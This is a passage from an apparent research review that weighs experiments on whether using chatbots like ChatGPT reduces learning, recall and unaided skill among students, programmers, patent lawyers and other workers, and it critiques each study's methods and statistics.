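Students who used ChatGPT also said they had spent 3.2 hours on the work, 45% less than the 5.8 hours the others reported. Barcaui used a statistical model to estimate how the groups would have scored if they had all studied for the same amount of time. The estimated gap was 6.5 points, down from 11, and Barcaui concludes that ChatGPT did harm beyond the lost study time.

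That conclusion is hard to rely on. The students reported their own hours, and the two groups' hours barely overlapped. The gap of 2.6 hours is more than twice the SD within either group, so few ChatGPT users can have studied as long as the typical student without it, and the model has to extrapolate. Some of the published figures for study time are also inconsistent. The adjustment lowers the average of the group without AI by 3.5 points and raises that of the ChatGPT group by only 1 point, although a single correction for study time should move two groups of this size by about the same amount. The original 11-point gap doesn't depend on the study-time data.

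It is also unclear how much of the test covered what each student had studied. Barcaui says that everyone studied the same set of topics, but also that each student was assigned one of them. The questions came from the whole set, so if students prepared only one topic, much of the test measured what they remembered from classmates' presentations or already knew. Nobody checked whether the control group avoided chatbots, although 62% of them were frequent users. If some did use one, and it harmed their memory, the true gap would be larger than 11 points.

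Barcaui interprets the result as faster forgetting, but the experiment had no test at the end of the two weeks. The published chart of forgetting starts both groups at an assumed 100% on the first day. The ChatGPT users may have forgotten faster, or they may have learned less to begin with.

### Programming students who finished sooner

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested students straight after the work and again 48 hours later, so their results can separate the two explanations. They gave beginners at a university in Sydney 30 minutes to complete three short programming tasks in C. The analysis covers 29 students who had ChatGPT-4.5 and 26 who could use only Google, with its AI features turned off. The students then answered ten open questions about the tasks without access to their code. Three markers scored the answers without knowing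 which group they came from, and their scores agreed closely.

| Average | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Minutes spent on the tasks | 16.4 | 24.1 |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

ChatGPT users did much better work in 32% less time but remembered less of it. Their recall was already 12 points lower right after the tasks, and the gap barely changed over the next two days (0.71 SD at first, 0.77 SD after 48 hours). So they had taken in less while working, and didn't clearly forget faster.

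Some of the questions were about the program each student had just submitted, and the first asked for a line of their own code. Straight after the tasks, 85% of the students without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. People probably remember a line they typed better than one they pasted in, but a programmer can understand how a program works without remembering its exact wording. Bergh and Vassar didn't ask the students to solve a new problem unaided, so the results can't show whether the students who used ChatGPT had become worse at programming than the others.

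By other measures, the ChatGPT users seemed less involved in the work. As the tasks got harder, their reported mental effort rose less than that of the students who had worked with Google. On average, they considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% for the Google group.

Of the 29 ChatGPT users, 15 pasted in the instructions or the starting code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check it or find errors. Bergh and Vassar don't report recall separately for these two groups, so it's unknown whether the loss came mainly from the students who pasted. One student who used ChatGPT as a tutor, asking for questions and hints instead of solutions, got caught in a circular exchange and ran out of time on the second task.

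Barcaui adjusted for time, but Bergh and Vassar deliberately didn't, because ChatGPT itself affects how long students take. Comparing students who worked equally long would mean matching unusually slow ChatGPT users with unusually fast students from the other group, and the two may also differ in ability or interest. Without an adjustment, the result is the total effect of ChatGPT, including the effect of finishing sooner.

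### Two inconclusive studies of essay writing

Neither of the experiments that found losses involved essays. Another randomised experiment gave 117 university students a writing task, with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or writing-analytics software, or no extra help for the control group. Essay scores improved most with ChatGPT, but the four groups didn't differ significantly in how much knowledge they gained, how well they could transfer it to other problems, or how motivated they were after the task.

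The groups worked differently, for example in how often and in what order they planned and checked their work. The researchers warn that ChatGPT may encourage "metacognitive laziness", in which students leave the monitoring of their own thinking to the tool. This could explain better essays without more knowledge, but the experiment is too small to show that knowledge didn't improve. With four groups of about 29, the margin of error for the difference between any two is roughly 0.5 SD either way. If the measured difference was near zero, the results would be consistent with a gain as large as Middlebury's or a loss of the same size.

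An MIT study by Kosmyna and colleagues has attracted more attention because it recorded people's brain activity, through the scalp, as they wrote essays over four months. According to Bergh and Vassar's summary, people who used AI showed the lowest neural engagement, felt the least ownership of their essays, and struggled to quote from them. The difficulty with quoting resembles the programming students' trouble recalling their own code. The lower brain activity is weaker evidence of lost learning, since people who hand over part of a task have less to do.

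In the last session of the MIT study, people who had been using ChatGPT had to write without it. Only 18 people took part in that session. If they were split evenly into two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about one standard deviation, so the session could reliably detect only a very large effect.

### Why the results conflict

The three experiments with the clearest results differ in many ways at once:

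| | Middlebury essays | Brazilian presentations | Sydney programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 |
| Students tested | 210, then 205 | 85 of 120 | 55 of 59 |
| Time allowed | Up to 35 minutes | Two weeks | Up to 30 minutes |
| Time used, with / without AI | About 33 minutes in both groups | 3.2 / 5.8 hours | 16.4 / 24.1 minutes |
| Control group | Set text, web search, library | Notes, textbooks, web search, library | Google without AI features |
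| Test | Multiple choice and essay on the topic | Multiple choice on a set of topics | Open questions on the tasks and the student's own code |
| Delay | None and one week | 45 days | None and 48 hours |
| Test result with AI, in SDs | +0.28, then +0.21 | −0.68 | −0.71, then −0.77 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the delayed results from Middlebury and Brazil. They are about 0.9 SD apart, and allowing for the uncertainty in both, the true difference is probably at least 0.4 SD.

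Study time could explain much of the conflict. In the two experiments with losses, students with AI stopped sooner, and they saved more than the 22% of study time at which a Middlebury student would learn as much with AI as without it. If ChatGPT had raised learning per minute by 28% in those experiments too, the Brazilian students, who saved 45% of their time, would still have learned 29% less, and the programmers, who saved 32%, would have learned 13% less. On the recall quiz, the programmers with ChatGPT scored 23% lower than the others. In Brazil, assuming that students who knew nothing would have scored 20% by guessing among five options, the ChatGPT users' score above that level was also 23% lower. These comparisons are crude because the tests partly measured knowledge that the students already had, but they show that a chatbot could raise learning per minute in all three places and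 still leave students with less learning in two of them.

Students also had different reasons to learn. At Middlebury, staff told students that they would have to demonstrate their understanding, and they could win money for correct answers. The Brazilian students prepared a presentation that nobody graded and didn't know they would be tested. The programmers knew there would be a follow-up, but their reward didn't depend on their answers. ChatGPT did at least some of the writing for about 36% of the Middlebury students who used it, while just over half of the programmers pasted in the task and accepted the answer. This fits Contractor and Reyes's model, in which students who care less about the knowledge delegate more. But a programming task has a complete, checkable solution that a student can copy, so the difference could come from the subject as much as from the incentives.

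The choice of test questions may matter too. The Middlebury questions covered a topic that every student had also read about in the same short text. Some of the programming questions covered details of a solution that ChatGPT had often written, which put its users at a disadvantage even if they understood the ideas equally well.

The length of the delay probably explains less. The programming students who used ChatGPT were behind within minutes of finishing. At Middlebury, the advantage in test points nearly halved in a week, but fading alone wouldn't turn an advantage into a loss. The control groups don't obviously explain the difference either, since all three relied on web searches and ordinary reading. The models were all of a similar generation. Today's chatbots are better at both explaining a topic and writing the essay, so it is hard to predict whether using them would improve or worsen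 the results.

Other trials suggest that students gain on average. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised experiments, many of them in maths, coding or medicine, that compared students who had used AI with students who hadn't on a test taken without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.29. Barcaui's experiment isn't among the 14, though it seems to meet their criteria. Including it would lower the average, but one study of 85 people wouldn't change it much. The pooled average can't settle the question of study time, because some trials fixed the time and others let students decide.

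These data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. None of the experiments randomly assigned study time, and the Middlebury and Sydney students chose whether to ask for explanations or answers. The studies also differ in their tests, delays, subjects and universities, and any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

A direct test would randomly assign whether students may use a chatbot and whether they must study for a set time or may leave when they finish. Everyone would then take the same tests at the same delays. If study time is the explanation, AI should raise scores when study time is fixed and lower them when it is not. The experiment would have to be considerably larger than existing ones. Having the usual 80% chance of detecting a 0.4 SD difference between AI's effects under the two rules would require nearly 800 students, almost four times as many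 as at Middlebury.

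## Workers tested after the assistant is taken away

A firm that uses a chatbot to write better texts faster loses part of the gain if its staff get worse at what the chatbot can't do, such as catching its mistakes. Several research teams have tested workers without AI after they had used it, in some studies for a ten-minute task and in others regularly for up to three months.

### A reply to the boss

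*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, reports an online experiment run from September to November 2025 with 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. Each participant got an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store, with a report attached, and had to write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1 with the report already loaded.

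The researchers compared 520 people who had completed less than half of a post-secondary degree or diploma with 654 who had completed more. GPT-5 mini marked every reply ten times against a rubric, with two thirds of the score for content and a third for writing. Two economics students also marked a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used AI, and their marks agreed closely with the model's.

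The scores below are in SDs above the average of the less educated people who worked without AI:

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply written without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Reply written with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Unaided questions afterwards, people who had no AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Unaided questions afterwards, people who had AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In the replies, AI closed three quarters of the gap between the education groups, and the remaining 0.14 SD could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI also scored far higher than more educated people without it.

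Most of the gain was in quality. With AI, the less educated group saved about one minute out of 10.7, or 9%, and the more educated group saved 1.5 minutes out of 10.4, or 15%, though the difference between the two savings could be due to chance. A study that measured only time would have found a small benefit that was somewhat larger for the better educated, and would have missed the narrowing of the gap between the groups.

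### Questions a few minutes later

After sending the reply, everyone answered three questions without the assistant. In the first, the boss hadn't read the email and asked for the problem's root cause. The other two were multiple-choice questions about the chart in the report and a fact from the task. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations (SD) higher than those who hadn't, while the gain for the more educated was 0.07 SD and not statistically significant.

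Cruces and colleagues conclude that the gains on the main task didn't come purely from delegating work to the AI. If they had, AI users might have done worse than the control group once the AI was gone, but they did not. The researchers also divided AI users by how much of the task they had asked for help with, and by whether they had spent more or less time on it than the median. Among those who asked for a lot of help, slower and faster workers wrote equally good replies. On the unaided questions, however, the slower workers scored 0.73 SD above people who had asked for little help and worked quickly, while the faster workers scored only 0.07 SD above that group.

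So the AI's answer was enough to produce a good email, but people apparently had to spend time on it before they could explain the problem themselves. However, they chose how long to spend, and those who took longer may be more careful readers. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, but none of those factors measures how carefully someone reads.

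The questions are a weak test of skill, partly because they favoured people who had used AI. The first one asked for the diagnosis that participants had just sent to their boss. Someone who let the AI find the root cause and then read its reply could repeat the cause a few minutes later, while an unaided participant who never found it could not. All of the gain came from this question. On the multiple-choice questions, earlier access to AI made no difference in either group.

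The delay is also too short to show harm. Ten minutes with an assistant could hardly damage anyone's ability to analyse a business problem, so finding no damage afterwards is weak evidence of what a year of use would do. A stronger test would give people a new problem to solve alone some weeks later.

The education gap also partly returned. Among people who had used AI, it was 0.14 SD in the replies and 0.20 SD on the questions. Those figures may overstate how much of the narrowing lasted, because the questions separated the groups less to begin with. Among people who had not used AI, the gap on the questions was 0.30 SD. The gap was a third smaller among AI users, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.40).

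### Narrower gaps between workers

Many other studies find that AI helps the weakest or least experienced workers most while they are using it. In Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment, the lower-scoring writers gained the most. Among the Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4, those who had scored in the lower half without AI improved by about 43%, and those in the top half by 17%. Cruces and colleagues also cite three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more for less experienced developers.

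As with Noy and Zhang's writers, a narrower gap doesn't show that the weaker workers have caught up in skill, because many may have handed in the AI's text. In Argentina, 64% of the replies from people who used the assistant included a full copy of its text, and less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in all of it. Better educated participants more often combined the AI's text with their own and gave the assistant more detailed instructions.

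AI can also widen gaps. Cruces and colleagues mention a field experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Average revenue and profit didn't change, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. An entrepreneur has to judge the advice and then act on it, whereas someone writing to a fictional boss only has to send the answer. That may be why the weaker participants gained in the writing experiment and lost in the Kenyan one.

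### Support agents during outages

The best evidence that workers keep some of the gain comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025), which did not set workers a test. It studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% to 34% among new or lower-skilled agents, while the most experienced gained little.

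*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that during outages of the assistant, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. This evidence is more convincing than a quiz because the agents were doing their normal job with real customers. The outages also came after continued use of the assistant, which gives learning more time to show up than a single session does.

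Support agents get faster with practice anyway, so the fair comparison is with equally experienced colleagues who hadn't yet been given the assistant. Speed is only part of the job, since a quick answer can be wrong. Agents also answer similar questions all day, so someone who has read the AI's suggested reply to a billing problem twenty times may well remember it the next time. That is useful learning, but it is closer to memorising good answers than to becoming a better writer. Someone who writes a different report each month gets less of that repetition.

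### Patent lawyers after three months

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), the experiment closest to professional writing, tested lawyers who write patent applications. An application describes an invention and sets out claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. One careless word in a claim can narrow that protection.

Park's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the paper, describes an experiment with 133 lawyers from eleven American law firms that do patent work for Google. The researchers randomly gave 90 of them InFlow, a writing tool that Google was developing, for three months. The other 43 kept their usual legal software. InFlow could rewrite passages, insert text, comment on drafts and look for inconsistencies. Google updated it several times during the trial, which ran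 from May 2025 to February 2026, and at one point made Gemini 2.5 Pro its main chat model.

All the lawyers did the same tasks, based on fictional inventions. Six lawyers from a separate firm marked the work, two to each submission, without knowing who had used AI.

| Planned day | Task | Who could use AI | Finished, control / AI group | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Draft part of an application | AI group | 35 / 70 | +0.34 SD |
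| 90 | Draft part of another, harder one | AI group | 31 / 67 | +0.38 SD |
| 90 | Correct a draft full of errors | Nobody | 29 / 62 | Seniors +0.45 SD, juniors no average gain |

The correction task resembles the way patent lawyers check one another's documents. The lawyers had to find substantive and stylistic errors in a draft and comment on its strengths and weaknesses. Among other things, they had to look for words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow a claim.

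Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, gained more than seniors on the drafting tasks, just as less educated people gained more in Argentina. But on the correction task, where nobody had AI, they did no better on average than juniors in the control group. A firm that judged them by their drafts would have concluded that AI was helping its juniors most. In Lichtenberg's *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Autor warns young professionals about "the illusion of competence".

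Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that the juniors had more strong scores and more low ones than the control group. Yao reports that Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others. They also suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can learn much from AI-assisted practice.

### How much the lawyers' results can show

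Only 24 juniors finished the correction task, 17 with AI and 7 without. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 0.9 SD either way, so the juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. A trial would need about 160 juniors, split evenly, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.45 SD. The split in the juniors' scores is just as uncertain, because a few people can produce it and seven lawyers give a poor idea of the normal spread.

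The seniors' result is only slightly firmer. By the same rough calculation, the margin of error for 45 seniors with AI and 22 without is about 0.5 SD, slightly more than the estimated gain. Adjusting for differences between firms may have made the estimate more precise. Still, this experiment is too small to establish that AI builds skill in seniors and not in juniors, because that claim depends on the difference between two uncertain numbers.

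The test may also have favoured seniors, since the researchers describe the correction task as close to the judgments that senior lawyers normally make without AI. Nobody tested whether the juniors had become better or worse at drafting alone, which they may or may not have been practising during the three months.

The registered plan, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), called for up to 350 participants, who would correct sample drafts at the start and again three months later. The researchers gave only one correction task, at the end. A starting score would have let them measure how much each lawyer changed, which helps a lot when groups are small. About a third of the lawyers dropped out before the correction task, though in nearly equal proportions from both groups.

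Google paid for the experiment and supplied the tool, and all but one of the seven researchers work there, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Autor, an economist at MIT, is also a visiting fellow at Google. The graders came from another firm and didn't know who had used AI, which limits how much Google's involvement could have influenced the results. The result for juniors also doesn't make the tool look good.

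### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library (a package of ready-made code), some with an AI assistant and some without, and then quizzed everyone without AI. Those who had used AI scored lower on average, and Contractor and Reyes describe the difference as substantial. Tamkin also co-wrote the Anthropic study that estimated time savings from chat records, so the finding doesn't come from someone with an interest in making AI look harmful.

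Yao reports that programmers who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. People who handed over the whole task gained some speed but learned less. As at Middlebury College, people chose how to use the AI, so part of the difference may come from differences between the people who made each choice.

The results for the support agents and the programmers conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. The agents did the same kind of work with and without the assistant, and the study measured their speed during outages. The programmers had to understand something new, and a quiz tested whether they did. Seeing an assistant's good answers can help someone handle similar questions later but still leave them unable to explain how a piece of code works. Writers need both kinds of knowledge.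 A junior press officer can learn the standard layout of a press release from ten AI drafts, but deciding what the news is in a confusing set of facts may take practice that the AI removes.

### Juniors who learn by drafting

*Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how lawyers usually train on the job. A junior drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up heavily, and the junior revises it. The junior learns by working out the argument and then seeing where it failed. If a chatbot writes the first draft, the senior's corrections apply to the chatbot's reasoning, and the junior may not know what that reasoning was.

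Part of the problem may be how beginners use AI. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals as they worked with AI. The experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while the novices more often delegated, pasted and skimmed. The approaches that preserved people's understanding also tended to get less of the task done, so a junior with a deadline has a reason to choose an approach that teaches less. Because the study was small and expertise can't be assigned at random, this explanation still needs to be tested.

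The stage at which a junior uses AI may matter too. Four law professors at the University of Minnesota ran a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, one group had AI from the start and the other used it only as a final editor. One of the professors explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the students who used AI early did better later, even after the researchers took it away, which surprised the researchers. The result suggests that AI can help beginners understand unfamiliar legal material, which then makes unaided work easier. But the unaided work was part of the same exercise, and the trial compared two ways of using AI rather than comparing AI with no AI.

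None of these studies took people who were new to a job, let some of them write with a chatbot for a year and then had all of them write alone. The Argentine experiment lasted about 20 minutes, and the one with lawyers lasted three months and included few juniors. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary, argues that firms are also hiring fewer juniors because AI now does the routine work that used to train them. Experiments with existing employees can't detect any such loss because they don't include the people firms never hired.

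Experienced workers may also do worse once the assistant is taken away. Scientific American reports on physicians in Poland who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies before they got an AI system that flags precancerous growths, available only on some days. They found at least one growth in 28.4% of procedures before the system arrived and in 22.4% of procedures done without it afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth. This was not a randomised experiment, so other changes, such as different patients, could explain some of the fall. Spotting growths on a screen is also very different from writing. Still, the rate fell within months among highly experienced physicians, which is a reason not to assume that senior writers would be unaffected.

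### What professional writers say

No test of this kind exists for people who write for a living, but some have described their own habits. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 professional writers about how much they saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator, and whether they did anything to keep up their own skills.

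Writers who mainly saw AI as a rival said they did more to maintain their skills but were less satisfied and under more strain. Those who mainly saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction but did less to maintain their skills. Writers who strongly saw it as both reported high productivity and did a lot to maintain their skills, though they were less satisfied than those who saw it only as a collaborator.

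Varanasi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the collaborators are more productive but their skills deteriorate over the long term. The survey can't show that deterioration, as the researchers questioned people once and never tested their writing. They sensibly asked about practice because professionals may not notice their skills fading, but people who practise less haven't necessarily become worse writers. The chatbot may also not be the cause of the difference in practice, since someone who takes pride in writing unaided may both practise more and resent the chatbot. The productivity figures are self-reported too, and could be as wrong as those of METR's programmers.

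## Experiments that vary how the help is given

The Middlebury students chose whether to ask ChatGPT for explanations or have it write for them. In other studies, researchers have randomly assigned the kind of help. Some gave one group a chatbot that answers questions and another a chatbot that only gives hints. Others let some people start with AI while the rest began alone. Researchers can't control how people use the help, since a student can ignore a hint. Few of these experiments involve writing, and some of the largest are about maths.

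### Answers or hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots built on GPT-4 in a Turkish high school maths course (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). The trial ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute sessions (Dolan, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026). Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which the researchers had set up to give hints and protect learning. A control group practised without AI, and all three groups took the exams without AI.

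| Compared with students who had no AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score | 17% lower | About the same |

These are relative changes, and a score can rise by 127% only if it starts below 44% of the maximum. The control students were therefore losing more than half the marks on the practice problems, so their scores had a lot of room to improve. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and then did worse alone.

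Students who got hints from GPT Tutor scored higher in both practice and the exam than students whose chatbot gave them answers. But although GPT Tutor students more than doubled their practice scores, they did no better in the exam than students who had never had AI.

Li, Liu and Ye (2026) report a better result for hints in *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?*, a trial with 583 students in 12 analytics courses. According to *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the paper, one group practised with a search engine, one with ordinary ChatGPT, and one with a version given an extra instruction of about 200 words. It was told to break problems down and supply background knowledge, but never to give the final answer. Both versions used GPT-4.

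Students with ordinary ChatGPT scored 7.1 points higher than the search group in practice but 4.2 points lower on a paper exam without any tools. Students with the guided version, made with a one-paragraph change, scored 9.2 points higher than the search group on the exam, and so 13.4 points higher than students with ordinary ChatGPT.

Students spent about half a minute longer on each problem with the guided version than with ordinary ChatGPT, an increase of 49%. They practised about 13 problems each, so the extra time came to six or seven minutes in total. *The Answer Machine* doesn't report the guided group's practice scores, so it is unclear whether guidance also lowered them.

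The review links each extra minute of practice with the guided version to 4.3 more exam points, and extra time with ordinary ChatGPT to no gain. Students chose how long to practise, so keener students may have practised longer, which may explain part of the link. If the figure refers to minutes per problem, the extra half minute would account for only about 2 of the 13 points, and the rest would have to come from how students used the time.

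Guided students beat the control group in this trial but only matched it in Turkey, perhaps because hints help people who already know enough to use them. In the analytics courses, students who were more familiar with the subject gained more from the guided version. The Turkish students, who struggled with the practice problems, may have had less knowledge to build on. The control groups also differed, since the one in the analytics trial could use a search engine.

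Neither trial tested writing. In the analytics courses, ordinary ChatGPT lowered scores by 7.7 points on questions with set options, such as multiple choice. That loss was larger than the loss on the exam overall, so the loss must have been smaller on questions that students answered in their own words. Hints are also harder to design for essays. A maths tutor can withhold the answer, but a writing tutor that suggests a better argument or a clearer sentence supplies part of the essay.

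### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also stop trying once the chatbot is gone. Its three randomised experiments involved 1,222 American adults recruited on Prolific. Two used fraction problems, and one used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. People worked through 5 to 12 questions, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given GPT-5 every solution in advance, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions to do alone.

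People could skip any question, and wrong answers didn't affect their pay. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Last three questions, all unaided | People analysed | Solved, control / AI | Skipped, control / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 74% / 57% | 11% / 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 77% / 71% | 7% / 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% / 76% | 1% / 8% |

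The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass that test without knowing any maths. After all exclusions, the control group lost 26% of its members and the AI group 3%, so the control group probably lost more of its weakest people. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by giving everyone a short test without AI beforehand. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points (0.20 SD), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The gaps in solving and skipping were both clear in the reading experiment, though that experiment was much smaller.

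The loss seems to be concentrated among people who asked for answers, but the evidence comes only from the second experiment, where people reported how they had used the AI. The people who said they had mainly got answers from it, about 61%, solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, nearly the same as the control group's 77%. People who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%.

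These people chose whether and how to use the chatbot, which matters when interpreting the 89%. Ignoring an available chatbot is unlikely to make someone better at fractions, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more determined to start with. The groups' scores on the short test beforehand didn't differ significantly, but that test had only three easy problems, so it could have missed a difference.

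If the 6-point loss in the randomised comparison fell entirely on the 61% who asked for answers, they would have lost about 10 points on average. They scored 12 points below the control group, which is close. The loss may therefore have fallen only on people who asked for answers, but the data would also fit a smaller loss spread across everyone, if weaker people were more likely to ask for answers.

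These results don't show that people lost a skill. The control group had just practised on similar problems, while many AI users had not. Liu and colleagues also suggest that once people have seen AI solve problems in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder. People had no financial reason to persist, so the effect might disappear when something depends on the result. The researchers also didn't test them again later, so it might disappear within the hour.

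### Starting alone and asking later

People can also use a chatbot that gives full answers, but only after trying the task themselves. In *Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026), one group worked on a creative problem-solving task without AI, another used ChatGPT however they liked, and a third had to come up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT to develop and evaluate them. Everyone then did a second task alone.

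Free use of ChatGPT made people more creative on the first task, but on the second they did no better than people who had never had it. The think-first group learned more and did best on the second task, but gained nothing on the first.

Participants who used ChatGPT freely mostly told it to produce solutions, while the think-first group more often used it to improve their own ideas. Wong and Qiu found that this difference statistically explained part of the think-first group's later advantage in originality. But they had prescribed both the order and the kind of use, so the experiment can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of asking ChatGPT for improvements. Mirończuk (2026) cautions in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that the order may not matter in the same way for other tasks.

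*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment that did involve writing, and that varied only when people could use the chatbot and how long they had. The 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to clean up water it had polluted. They read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay justifying their decision, in either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot based on GPT-4o, with all the documents loaded, was available in the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or never.

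The essay score added points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on their reliability, and subtracted points for errors, made-up information and repetition. An AI model marked the essays, and one of the researchers checked 100 participants' essays. After writing, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

| When people could use AI | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled after 30 minutes |
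|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end scored about half as much as those who had it at the start, and 38% of them couldn't use it effectively. With 30 minutes, those who started alone scored about a point higher, but no two groups differed significantly. Zhi and colleagues write in their abstract that early access "impaired" performance when people had enough time, which is stronger than their comparisons support, though they can show that the effect of timing depends on how much time people have.

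The one clear benefit of late access was that, with 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it. Both groups made the same number of arguments, but some people with late access had argued only one side and added points for the other after consulting the chatbot. People who had AI throughout remembered about a third less of the documents than those without it. The experiment measured what people took in from the documents, but without a second essay it can't show whether anyone became a better writer.

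Jennifer Meyer, who studies writing at the University of Vienna, thinks students should write a first draft before asking AI for feedback. In a trial published in 2024, Meyer gave AI feedback to 200 German high school students who had drafted an essay in English, and told 250 others to revise without it. The students who got feedback revised their essays better and said they were more motivated to revise, according to The Hechinger Report. But when everyone wrote a new essay on a different topic, the feedback group did no better than the others.

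In this trial, feedback after a draft improved that draft, but one round of it didn't noticeably improve the next essay. Meyer doesn't know how many rounds would be enough, and worries that AI could harm very weak writers and young children who haven't yet learned the basics. The trial doesn't test the advice to wait, because both groups wrote their first drafts alone. The MIT essay study fits that advice, since brain activity rose when people who had first written alone were given ChatGPT, though brain activity is only weak evidence of learning.

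### Less help, or a pause before accepting it

Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, varied how much AI help people could get. They randomly divided 24 students into three groups of eight and asked each student to write an essay of at least 300 words on whether students should choose courses for interest or for jobs. One group had no AI and another had unlimited use of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The third could send Gemini three prompts and got replies of up to 100 words.

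| | No AI | Limited | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 22.5 | 27.8 | 30.4 |
| Words written | 329 | 439 | 383 |
| Average grade | 88.7% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Would submit the essay as their own work | Not reported | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Students with unlimited access to AI took 35% longer than those without it, and two writing-centre consultants gave both groups practically the same grade. The chatbot didn't remember earlier messages, which confused some students and may have slowed them down. The unlimited group's essays were also closer in meaning to the AI's replies than the limited group's were (0.55 compared with 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1). With so few students, that difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference in how many would submit the essay as their own.

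Even a larger study with this design couldn't show that the number of prompts mattered, because the limited group also got a different kind of help. Its chatbot had instructions to give general guidance and encourage students to develop their own ideas. Christenson and colleagues didn't give students a later task without AI, so they can't say whether limiting access helped anyone learn.

An even smaller pilot, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), varied which part of the writing AI could help with. Thirteen Korean undergraduates each wrote two essays, with ChatGPT helping on ideas, on sentences, on both or on neither. All five who got help with sentences felt less confident after the second essay than after the first. The two who got help with ideas felt more confident on average, mostly because one student's confidence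 rose a lot. These results are about confidence, not skill, and two people are too few to support any conclusion about the kind of help.

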